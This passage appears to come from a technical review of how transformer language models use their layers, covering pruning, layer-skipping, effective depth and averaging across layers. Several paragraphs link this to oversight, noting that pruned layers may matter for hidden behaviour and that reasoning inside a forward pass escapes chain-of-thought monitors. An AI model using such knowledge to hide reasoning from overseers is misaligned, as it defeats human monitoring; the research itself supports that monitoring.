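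Men and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they removed nine of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score on XSum, a news summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Adding small replacement networks and retraining raised the XSum score only to 4.89. In a 4-bit version of the same model, removing the layers left the MMLU score at 43% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 8 to 41. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens.

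The last layer is an exception to the rule that deep layers are easy to remove. It changes the stream a great deal, so Gromov and colleagues always kept it. Men and colleagues tested its two steps separately in Llama 2 7B, using text from books. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only the feed-forward step raised it to 12.4, while removing only attention barely changed it. Men and colleagues suggest that this feed-forward step is in effect part of the output stage, together with the unembedding.

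If so, a model that doesn't have to predict tokens should be able to do without it. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* with four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They cut off the top layers and trained the rest to turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. Removing up to 30% of the layers caused almost no loss of quality. This is mildly encouraging for probes, which also need a good representation of the text rather than a prediction of the next token.

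### Skipping and swapping layers

Removing a large block and retraining shows little about what each layer does. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made one small change at a time, without retraining. They either skipped a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared the output with the intact model's.

The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and the middle layers were the most robust. Skipping the first layer ruined the models' predictions. Lad and colleagues think this layer extends the embedding, so without it every later layer gets unusable input. Belrose and colleagues had also found that only the first layer was crucial when they deleted layers one by one. Swapping the last two layers badly damaged Pythia's output but left GPT-2's mostly intact.

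Models with more layers were more robust, but this may not mean that they are more redundant. One layer is a twelfth of the smallest GPT-2 and a forty-eighth of the largest, so skipping one removes a much smaller share of the largest model's computation. Lad and colleagues make a similar point about the two families, noting that GPT-2's layers have fewer parameters than Pythia's. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and probably encourages redundancy.

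From these results and others, they propose that models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early attention focuses on the last few tokens; the first layer is essential |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens output gets little closer to the final prediction |
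| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, the logit lens output approaches the final prediction, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and the results are averages over many tokens that may each be processed differently. The boundary between the second and third stages also depends heavily on the logit lens, whose blank readings are weak evidence.

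The name of the third stage refers to ensemble averaging, the idea that many components do similar jobs and their errors partly cancel. This would explain why removing one layer does so little harm. Lad and colleagues tested the idea by training probes to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes trained on several of the relevant neurons did better than probes trained on one, but extra inputs usually help a probe whether or not the model averages those neurons. Self-repair, in which later components partly make up for a missing one, could also explain why the harm is so small.

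Swapping did less harm than skipping. This suggests that the order of neighbouring layers often doesn't matter much, but not that either layer is dispensable, because both still run. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping with a test that replaces one layer with a copy of another. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the replacement test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of test made no difference.

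Garcia also checked a standard measure of how similar the states at different layers are. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer selected using this measure raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with only 2.5% for the layer selected using the swap test. Whether a layer counts as redundant therefore depends on the test, and a similarity score is not a reliable guide.

### When the model has to write the answer

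Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) made the main correction to the early pruning results in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed about 25% of the layers from several models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the intact versions. They then compared classification and generation benchmarks. In classification, the testing program checks which of a few given options the model rates most likely. In generation, the model has to write a solution, code or a summary.

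Llama 3.1 8B, pruned by Block Influence, kept about 90% of its performance on classification but only 63.4% on generation. Part of the gap exists because random guessing would earn about half of the unpruned model's score on the seven classification tests, but almost nothing on the generation tests. Counting only performance above chance lowers the classification figure to roughly 83%, which is still well above 63.4%.

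The retraining data might have been too general, so Shrestha and colleagues also retrained pruned models on GSM8K. This time they updated all the weights, using about 54,000 solutions generated by the intact models. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%, but more than half of its training solutions were wrong.

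The same paper also reports higher scores than these. General retraining brought a pruned Llama to about 60% on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning brought a pruned Mistral to 28.5%. More data did not close the gap, though. With about ten times as much, Qwen improved at maths but got worse at summarising and at one of the coding tests, so its average on generative tasks barely changed. Shrestha and colleagues could not achieve full recovery with the methods and budgets they tried, but they don't claim it is impossible.

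Shrestha and colleagues tested a better-funded attempt, Minitron, which is Nvidia's pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers removed half the layers and then trained the model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained it somewhat further, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score in that comparison. However, Minitron lost twice the share of layers and was trained differently. Its developers also report better results after later training stages that the public version skipped. The result therefore shows that 94 billion tokens were not enough to recover the original's score in this case, but not how many would be.

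Newer models seem to be at least as sensitive. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether pruned models had lost the ability to solve problems or just solved them less often. Without retraining the pruned models, they gave each model hundreds or thousands of attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With half their layers removed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 9.4% and 5.4% of their original coverage of maths and coding problems. With 30% removed, the Qwen model solved 3 of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American maths competition, in 2,048 attempts at each, compared with 29 for the intact model.

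A failure that persists through 2,048 attempts is more than a slight loss of reliability, although unlimited attempts might have turned up more solutions and retraining would surely have helped. *ShortGPT* had concluded that models are more redundant in depth than in width, but Song and Zheng found the opposite on maths with Qwen3.5-4B. The model did better after losing 25% of its feed-forward width than after losing 25% of its layers, although removing layers also removes attention.

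*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a very small number of layers can ruin a model's long chains of reasoning while its scores on knowledge tests stay about the same. The pruned models tended to get stuck in loops and check their own work less.

### Arithmetic and brackets

A model with a layer removed might fail at long answers only because each token is slightly less reliable and the errors build up. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and gave the model arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer so errors could not build up across tokens. Removing some middle layers of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. These were often the same layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K.

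In one maths problem, a pruned model correctly set out to multiply 32 by 6 but gave the result as 364 instead of 192. In coding tests, removing layer 23 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets. Removing any one layer did little damage to most summaries, so the other failures are hard to attribute to a general loss of writing ability.

Such a test cannot show that layer 23 is where the model keeps track of brackets, because a later layer that depends on its output may do the tracking. Shrestha and colleagues use the single-layer tests only to identify possible failures, which they then look for in models with more layers removed. For Qwen2.5-7B with seven layers removed, they report:

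| Test (accuracy) | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first answer token only | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Supplying one missing closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Written answers are less accurate in every column, so errors do accumulate, but pruning also did severe damage where errors had almost no chance to accumulate.

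Pruning damaged the model's logic as well as its calculation. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained version. Faulty logic alone accounted for 67 errors in the first group and 66 in the second, while purely arithmetical errors rose from 14 to 23. But the pruned model got about 71% of all problems wrong, compared with 11% for the intact one, so as a share of all problems, logic errors rose from about 7% to 47% and arithmetical ones from about 1.5% to 16%.

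### Why one study found reasoning resilient

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, seem to contradict all this. They report that reasoning is "remarkably resilient" to pruning and that question answering is fragile. Their law predicts a pruned model's performance $\mathcal{L}$ from its original performance $\mathcal{L}_0$ and the fraction removed, $r$:

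$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0\,P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a faster decline, and $P_0$ is a fitted constant. For reasoning, the fitted values are $\alpha = 0.22$ and $P_0 = 0.95$, so a model that loses half its parameters keeps about 82% of its performance. For question answering, with $\alpha = 2.42$ and $P_0 = 1.45$, it keeps only 27%.

The difference comes largely from how the tests work. In all five reasoning benchmarks (PIQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag and two versions of ARC), the model chooses among given options. In CoQA, the only question-answering benchmark in the main study, it has to answer in its own words. Shrestha and colleagues would call the reasoning tests classification and the question-answering test generation, so the two papers largely agree.

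An extra experiment by Sengupta and colleagues supports this reading. They removed layers from GPT-OSS-20B and added CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question-answering test, to the tests they ran. For CoQA $\alpha$ was 3.53, but for CommonsenseQA it was only 0.52, close to the values for the reasoning tests. Guessing also raises the reasoning scores, since PIQA and WinoGrande offer just two options and a model that can no longer do the task still gets about half the answers right.

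The law is also a poor guide to layer pruning. The main figures combine layer removal with methods that delete individual weights or make layers narrower. When fitted to layer removal alone, the law explained only 20% of the variation, though it fit GPT-OSS-20B better.

The content of a task matters as well as the test format. In the experiments by Gromov and colleagues, HellaSwag scores fell immediately although the test is multiple-choice, while MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. Nobody has yet found a rule that predicts which tasks a model can still do after losing particular layers.

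### What a harmless removal shows

A layer can contribute as much as any other even if removing it leaves a benchmark score unchanged. In the made-up model from the first section, each of 64 layers adds 1 unit, and a behaviour appears whenever the total is above 50. Removing any 13 layers leaves 51 units, so the behaviour still appears, but removing one more stops it. Every layer contributes equally, yet a graph of the results would be flat and then drop suddenly, like the MMLU scores Gromov and colleagues reported. Real models may not work this way, but a flat stretch followed by a collapse is not evidence that the first layers removed contributed nothing.

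Results after retraining reveal even less about the original model, because retraining changes how the remaining layers behave. They show engineers that a model with fewer layers can do the task, but they don't show what the original model's layers do, which someone monitoring that model needs to know.

Benchmarks can also miss damage to abilities they don't test. Llama 2 7B lost nearly all its ability to summarise while its MMLU score hardly changed, and only the XSum results revealed the loss. None of the benchmarks in these studies tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or hides what it is doing. A layer that matters only for such behaviour could look redundant, so good benchmark scores without it don't justify leaving it unmonitored.

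## Whether deeper models add new computation or take smaller steps

The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 has 28 layers, and the 14-billion version has 48. The bigger model might use its extra 20 layers for computations that the smaller one can't do, or it might do much the same work in 48 smaller steps. With smaller steps, each layer would contribute less to any given behaviour. That would make it harder to change a behaviour by editing one layer, but not necessarily harder to get information by reading one layer.

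### Three hypotheses

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model could use its depth.

If layers work by composition, each one builds on the results of earlier layers to produce something more abstract. For example, early layers might handle grammar, middle layers meaning, and late layers reasoning. A deeper model could then reach levels of abstraction that a shallower one can't.

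Under the smooth-process hypothesis, the model moves its state along a smooth path from input to output, and each layer takes one step along it. A computer simulates a planet's orbit similarly, by calculating the planet's position at short intervals. More layers mean shorter steps, which follow the path more closely.

In ensemble averaging, many layers each approximate the same correction. Their errors differ and partly cancel, so adding layers makes the total more accurate.

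These ideas lead to different predictions. The last row of the table covers only the part of a model's loss that more layers could remove. Loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.

| | Composition | Smooth process | Ensemble averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made by each layer in a deeper model | About as large | Smaller | Smaller |
| Changes made by neighbouring layers | No clear prediction | Similar directions | Mostly unrelated directions |
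| Easy inputs | Stop changing early | Change throughout | Change throughout |
| Layer 14 of 28 best matches, in a 48-layer model | Layer 14 | Layer 24 | Layer 24 |
| Depth-related loss with $L$ layers | Depends on the data | Falls as $1/L^3$ after full training | Falls as $1/L$ |

A real model can mix all three. For example, it might compose a few large steps and use a group of similar layers for each.

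### A change halfway up Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of composition in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They mostly used ten problems from the maths test GSM8K, because earlier work had found that removing layers hurt performance most in maths.

They first divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model and then dropped sharply, most of all for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

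The direction of the contributions changed at about the same place. The first layer's contribution was at nearly right angles to the stream, which suggests that it added new material, and the next few layers mostly strengthened what was there. In most of the remaining layers in the first half, the contributions pointed against the stream, which suggests that these layers were erasing content. From around the middle on, layers mostly strengthened existing content.

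To test whether layers build on each other, the researchers skipped one layer and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. With $\bar{h}$ for the stream in the run with a skipped layer, the score for a later layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}) - (\bar{h}_\ell - \bar{h}_{\ell-1}) \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means that layer $\ell$ adds what it would have added if no layer had been skipped. The researchers took the highest score over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rare dependence would show up. Even so, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers did, though it affected the output at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The late layers therefore seem to do important work, but mostly independently of each other.

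Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. They conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token rather than computing results for later tokens to use. The logit lens output is consistent with this, since it starts to approach the final prediction around the halfway point.

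Some of this decline is unavoidable, because layer 75 can affect later positions only through attention in layers 76 to 80, whereas layer 5 can do so through attention in any of the 75 layers above it. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, and the measured one is abrupt. The text was also fixed in these runs. When a model writes its own text, its late layers help choose each token, and that token influences everything after it. Late layers can therefore affect later reasoning through the generated text, even if they hardly do so through the internal states.

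Ten prompts is a small sample, and it covers only one kind of task. The result is more convincing because several measures agree and because the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 show a similar pattern. The pattern was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Qwen 3 32B was different: its early layers seemed to work largely independently of each other, and it began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40. Csordás and colleagues describe it as using all its layers.

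They also found that deeper models tended to perform better across 132 open base models, even after they controlled for layer width.

### Matching a small model to a larger one

The most direct comparison of depths used the two Qwen2.5 models from the start of this section. Csordás and colleagues trained a separate linear map from each layer of the 28-layer model to each layer of the 48-layer one, 1,344 maps in total. Each map predicted the larger model's stream from the smaller model's stream on the same text, and they measured the error relative to the size of the stream.

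Layers at the same relative depth in the two models predicted each other best. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one. If the larger model had instead repeated the smaller one's work and then added 20 layers of new computation, layer 14 of one would best match layer 14 of the other, and the larger model's top layers would match nothing in the smaller one.

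This is good evidence against the simplest form of composition, but it comes from a single pair of models that also differ in width, and it doesn't rule out new computation. Suppose the larger model computes a result that the smaller one can't and writes it in a direction that holds 1% of the stream's squared length. A map that misses this result completely but predicts everything else perfectly has a relative error of only 0.1, so the match would look excellent. A map may also predict a result from something that usually accompanies it, just as a tuned lens can show an answer before the model has computed it.

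Some of the diagonal would probably appear in any case, because both streams start close to the embedding of the current token and end in a form suited to predicting the next one. Their first layers should therefore match each other, and so should their last layers, which makes the middle of the diagonal more informative than its ends.

### Where the turn comes depends on the measure

Hu and colleagues turned three of the measurements above into rules for finding a model's effective depth, the layer where it switches from building features to refining its output. They applied them to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The cosine rule picks the layer where the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. The other two rules use the logit lens. One picks the layer where the KL divergence from the final output falls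 below half its maximum, and the other picks the first layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the model's exceeds 0.3.

For the versions trained to follow instructions, tested on GSM8K, the relative depth of the turn was:

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Lens, KL divergence | Lens, top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
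| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Across all twelve models and three tests, the cosine rule usually gave figures between about 0.6 and 0.7, and the lens rules nearly always gave figures between 0.75 and 0.97. In the 32-billion-parameter model above, the cosine and top-five rules pick layers 14 apart. The lens figures are probably too high, because the logit lens can't decode many states that already hold the content in another format.

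Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly stable as models grow, with a mild rise on the lens measures. In this table, most of that rise comes between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, which both have 28 layers, so depth can't be the cause. It may have more to do with the width of the layers.

A stable ratio also fits more than one hypothesis. By the cosine rule, the turn comes about 21 layers up in the 7-billion-parameter model (a ratio of 0.75) and 47 layers up in the 32-billion-parameter model (0.73). The bigger model could be doing the same work in 47 smaller steps, or it could be doing 26 layers' worth of extra computation before it starts refining.

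Training a model to write long chains of thought didn't move the turn later. Hu and colleagues compared base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. On GSM8K, the cosine rule put the turn at layer 30 for both 14-billion-parameter versions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it put the turn at layer 46 before this training and layer 42 after. The most likely explanation is that these models reason better because they write more, not because they do more in each forward pass. Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found that harder problems made models use more of their depth.

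Hu and colleagues admit that their lens rules are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL rule put the turn at 0.07 on GSM8K but at 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tests. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) defines depth differently, by counting how many statistically distinguishable states the stream passes through. It finds fewer than 0.05 per layer in models with at least 7 billion parameters, which is fewer than two states for a model with 32 layers. The paper attributes the low number to correlated updates and warns against taking it to mean that the model wastes most of its layers. An effective depth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced it.

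### How the loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues tested their three hypotheses by comparing models of different depths. They first measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer, over about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90 degrees, while most layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees.

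Through the middle layers, 99.6% of tokens kept changing at a similar rate, whereas composition predicts that easy tokens should stop changing early. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents. In the Pythia models, the average angle by which each middle layer turned the residual stream was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the depth roughly halved the size of each step. The Qwen2.5 and OPT families gave similar results.

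Small steps are consistent with both the smooth-process hypothesis and ensemble averaging. If the process were smooth, neighbouring layers should change the residual stream in similar directions, but in these models they mostly didn't. This favours averaging, although Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to say how weak the correlation between neighbouring layers' updates should be without a baseline.

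They then looked at loss. They took 203 training results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, after leaving out the 40 with the highest loss, and fitted

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{constant}$$

where $m$ is the width of the stream, $L$ the number of layers and $D$ the amount of training text. The exponent for depth came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. It was 1.1 ± 0.2 when they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the others. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

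Averaging predicts an exponent of 1. Suppose each of $L$ layers contributes an independent error of size $1/L$. The total error is then about $\sqrt{L} \times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/L$. If the layers instead follow a smooth path, the error in each step is only about $1/L^2$, because the path bends less over a shorter step. Added the same way, these errors total about $1/L^{1.5}$, and the loss falls as $1/L^3$.

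Liu and colleagues checked this reasoning with small networks that have residual connections but no attention. A 128-layer "teacher" network produced the data, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate the teacher. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, which made the teacher's path jagged, the students' exponent stayed close to 1. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, which made the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 during training.

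The second result means that an exponent near 1 isn't enough to establish averaging. A smooth process also gives an exponent near 1 if training hasn't finished, and training was slowest when the teacher strongly favoured a few outputs, which is common in language. The weak correlation between neighbouring layers is therefore important evidence for averaging.

The fit to real models also has problems. Width and depth increase together in the Chinchilla models, so their effects are hard to separate. The paper also reports a second uncertainty estimate, from refitting on random resamples of the data. It is 15 times smaller than the ±0.3, but the larger estimate seems safer.

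Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which layers form groups with different jobs and average within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran much the same corrupt-and-restore test that ROME uses to choose a layer. Two groups of layers did the most to restore the answer, "Seattle". The earlier group seemed to retrieve facts about the tower, and the later one seemed to extract the city. A deeper model might have the same groups with more layers in each. This version fits the evidence better than pure averaging, which can't easily explain how a model gets from the tower to its city.

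### A possible source of averaging

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the softmax in attention may lead layers to do similar work, because it lets every layer focus on the same relevant tokens.

In one experiment, simplified transformers were trained to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and average their labels. Adding layers stopped helping after the first one or two in models with linear attention, which has no softmax and can't fully ignore irrelevant items. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling with depth $L$, roughly as $1/L$ towards a floor, for every kind of data tested.

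They explain the floor by splitting the loss. If the output is the average of $L$ predictions, one from each layer, then

$$\text{loss} = C + \frac{A - C}{L}$$

Here $A$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C$ is the average product of the errors of two different layers, which measures how much error they share. With $A = 1$ and $C = 0.2$, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.28 with ten and 0.208 with a hundred. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between layers, so a mistake that all the layers make remains at any depth.

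The simplified model has averaging partly built in. Its layers all read the same fixed context and its output averages their predictions, so the layers can't build on each other's results. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of averaging after they let layers update the context, but they don't claim that this mechanism operates in full language models.

### Evidence that layers depend on each other

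The strongest evidence against treating layers as independent comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. They measured what a set of neighbouring layers computes only when all of them run. For two layers, let $g_i(h)$ be what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$. The joint part is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

which is the difference that layer $i$ makes to layer $j$'s contribution. If layer 18 would add 5 units along some direction without layer 17 and 8 units with it, the joint part is 3. For larger sets, Kim and Lim run every possible subset of the layers and subtract everything that a smaller set can explain. This takes $2^k$ runs for $k$ layers, so they stopped at six.

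They applied this to seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, using copies saved during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the joint part of two neighbouring layers grew from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the later layer's contribution. For six layers, it grew from 0.02 to 1.40. The figure can exceed 1 because the measure combines several hypothetical contributions, so it isn't a share of the real one. The joint part grew in every model and for every set size.

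The joint part also mattered for the output. Kim and Lim subtracted either the joint part or a random vector of the same length from the stream, and subtracting the joint part raised perplexity more in all 35 comparisons. With three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector multiplied it by 2. The difference was far smaller in Amber-7B, where the corresponding factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

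Layers that only add independent corrections wouldn't behave like this. But the result doesn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, who found independence only in the second half of their model. In Pythia-410M, the joint parts became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers, so a model could compose in its lower half and average in its upper half. Some of the measured dependence may also come from the method itself, because removing a layer gives the next one an input unlike any it received in training.

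Kim and Lim's Pythia results allow a rough comparison of models of different depths, though the study wasn't designed for one. For pairs of layers, the joint part was 0.69 in the 16-layer model, about 0.6 in the two 24-layer models and about 0.55 in the two 32-layer models. In deeper models, then, each layer depended somewhat less on the one before it, as we would expect if deeper models take smaller steps. Sets of six layers showed no clear trend.

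They also found that layers with similar states tend to have smaller joint parts, but the correlation was weak. Two layers can leave the residual stream in similar states and still perform different computations.

### Why late layers do so little

The pre-norm design explains much of this. As the pruning scores showed, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, while each layer's output starts out about the same size, so late layers change the vector's direction less.

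*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that late layers also respond less to what comes before them. If an earlier layer changes the stream by 1 unit, Norm passes on a 10% change when the stream is 10 units long, but only a 1% change when it is 100 units long. When the stream is very long, a layer passes its input on almost unchanged and adds nearly the same thing whatever the layers just below it did. This would help explain why skipping a late layer in Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected the ones above it. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth.

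A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its late layers, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument.

The older post-norm design normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the stream can't keep growing. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether they used pre-norm or post-norm. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the late layers mattered most and the early ones could be removed. The comparison is well controlled, but the models are tiny. For larger models, Sun and colleagues could only compare pre-norm models such as Qwen3 with BERT-Large, a post-norm model built for a different purpose and tested on a different benchmark.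 They describe late layers as contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)".

Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of Norm in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which slows the growth of the stream. In their experiments, it lowered the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters. But Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, found no sign that it made a 1.7-billion-parameter model use its late layers more, so a method can evidently lower loss without making a model use its depth more fully. On one reasoning task, that model even reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than an ordinary model did.

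Kapl and colleagues had more success by starting with a few layers and repeatedly inserting copies of the middle ones during training. To see how much the late layers contributed, they used a tuned lens to read off an answer at every layer. An ordinary model was close to its final accuracy on the reasoning task by layer 18, whereas the grown models improved up to the last layer. The better of the two growing methods also raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.75% to 18.59%, with no change in loss on ordinary text. The grown models use the same pre-norm design as the ordinary one, so this design makes weak late layers likely but not inevitable.

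### Designs that use more of their depth

Newer designs replace the residual stream's plain addition. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, with narrower layers in the deeper models. When a standard pre-norm model went from 16 to 32 layers, its loss rose slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782. LayerNorm Scaling and the other changes to normalisation helped little, even though Shiwei Liu, one of the inventors of LayerNorm Scaling, also worked on *DepthBench*.

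Two designs, hyper-connections and Full Attention Residuals, improved with every increase in depth, up to 70 layers. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and learn how to mix them. Full Attention Residuals give each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the token. Going from 16 to 32 layers lowered the loss from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with Full Attention Residuals.

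Late layers in these designs also depend on each other more. Wang and colleagues applied the layer-skipping score from the Llama experiments to the last three-quarters of 32-layer models. The score exceeded 0.45 in about 1% of cases for the standard design, 7% for hyper-connections and 16% for Full Attention Residuals. Swapping two layers also did more harm in both new designs. Both results make their late layers look much less like an ensemble of interchangeable layers.

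It is less clear whether this matters for the models people use. Each design has a modified variant, and both variants lost much of the benefit in DepthBench. The hyper-connections variant, which restricts how the streams mix to keep large-scale training stable, did best at 24 layers. Block Attention Residuals, which group layers and let later ones choose only between groups, did best at 20 layers and got worse at 32. In the 32-layer version, the first eight layers made almost no use of each other's output. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses Block Attention Residuals, and Wang and colleagues say that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs. Their own tests went no higher than 1.6 billion parameters, where only Full Attention Residuals still showed a clear gain from depth.

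*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper models. Standard pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, while the paper's own design kept improving across almost the whole range of depths tested.

Results from Llama and Pythia may therefore not carry over to models with these new connections. Full Attention Residuals also change what a probe reads. In a standard model, anything a layer writes stays in the residual stream until another layer erases it. With Full Attention Residuals, each layer receives its own mixture of earlier layers' outputs, so information from layer 5 could be nearly absent from the input to layer 20 and return at layer 30. A probe on layer 20 might miss it.

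### A toy calculation

The following calculation illustrates what ensemble averaging, taken literally, would mean for a tool that uses one layer. It does not model any real network.

Suppose a behaviour corresponds to one direction in the stream, and each of $L$ layers adds a signal of $1/L$ along it. The total signal is then 1, however many layers the model has. Each layer also adds noise along this direction, with a standard deviation of $1/L$ and independent of the noise from other layers.

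Halfway up, $L/2$ layers have contributed, so the signal is 0.5. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of layers, so its standard deviation at that point is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{L}{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2L}}$$

and the signal-to-noise ratio is $0.5 \times \sqrt{2L} = \sqrt{L/2}$.

| | 32 layers | 128 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at half depth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Noise at half depth | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
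| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4 | 8 |
| Share of total signal lost by removing one layer | 3.1% | 0.8% |

Spreading the work over four times as many layers makes the behaviour easier to detect from a single layer, because the signal available to a probe at half depth is twice as clear. It also makes the behaviour harder to remove by disabling one layer, because doing so has only a quarter of the effect.

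This calculation assumes that all layers write in one shared direction, that none erases what another wrote, and that none changes its contribution in response to another. Real models break these assumptions. Csordás and colleagues saw a good deal of apparent erasing in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, and Kim and Lim found strong dependence between neighbouring layers. The calculation also assumes that the signal builds up evenly from the first layer, so it doesn't apply to a behaviour that forms only in the last quarter of the stack. A probe at half depth would find nothing in that case.

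The advantage for reading is especially fragile. If the noise in every pair of layers has a correlation of 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratios fall from 4 and 8 to about 2.5 and 3.0, and adding more layers can't raise the ratio above 3.2. The loss from removing one layer stays at 3.1% or 0.8%.

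## How much multi-step reasoning happens inside one forward pass

People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought see only what the model writes down. Any reasoning between one token and the next happens inside a forward pass, so the number of steps that fit into a pass limits how much reasoning monitors could miss. That limit depends mainly on the number of layers. Models may use far fewer steps than the limit allows, since their upper layers seem to work largely independently of each other.

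### Why layers limit the number of steps

Researchers call a prompt like "The capital of the country that gave the United States the Statue of Liberty is" a two-hop question. Unless a model has memorised the whole answer, it has to find the bridging fact, France, and then look up France's capital. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer.

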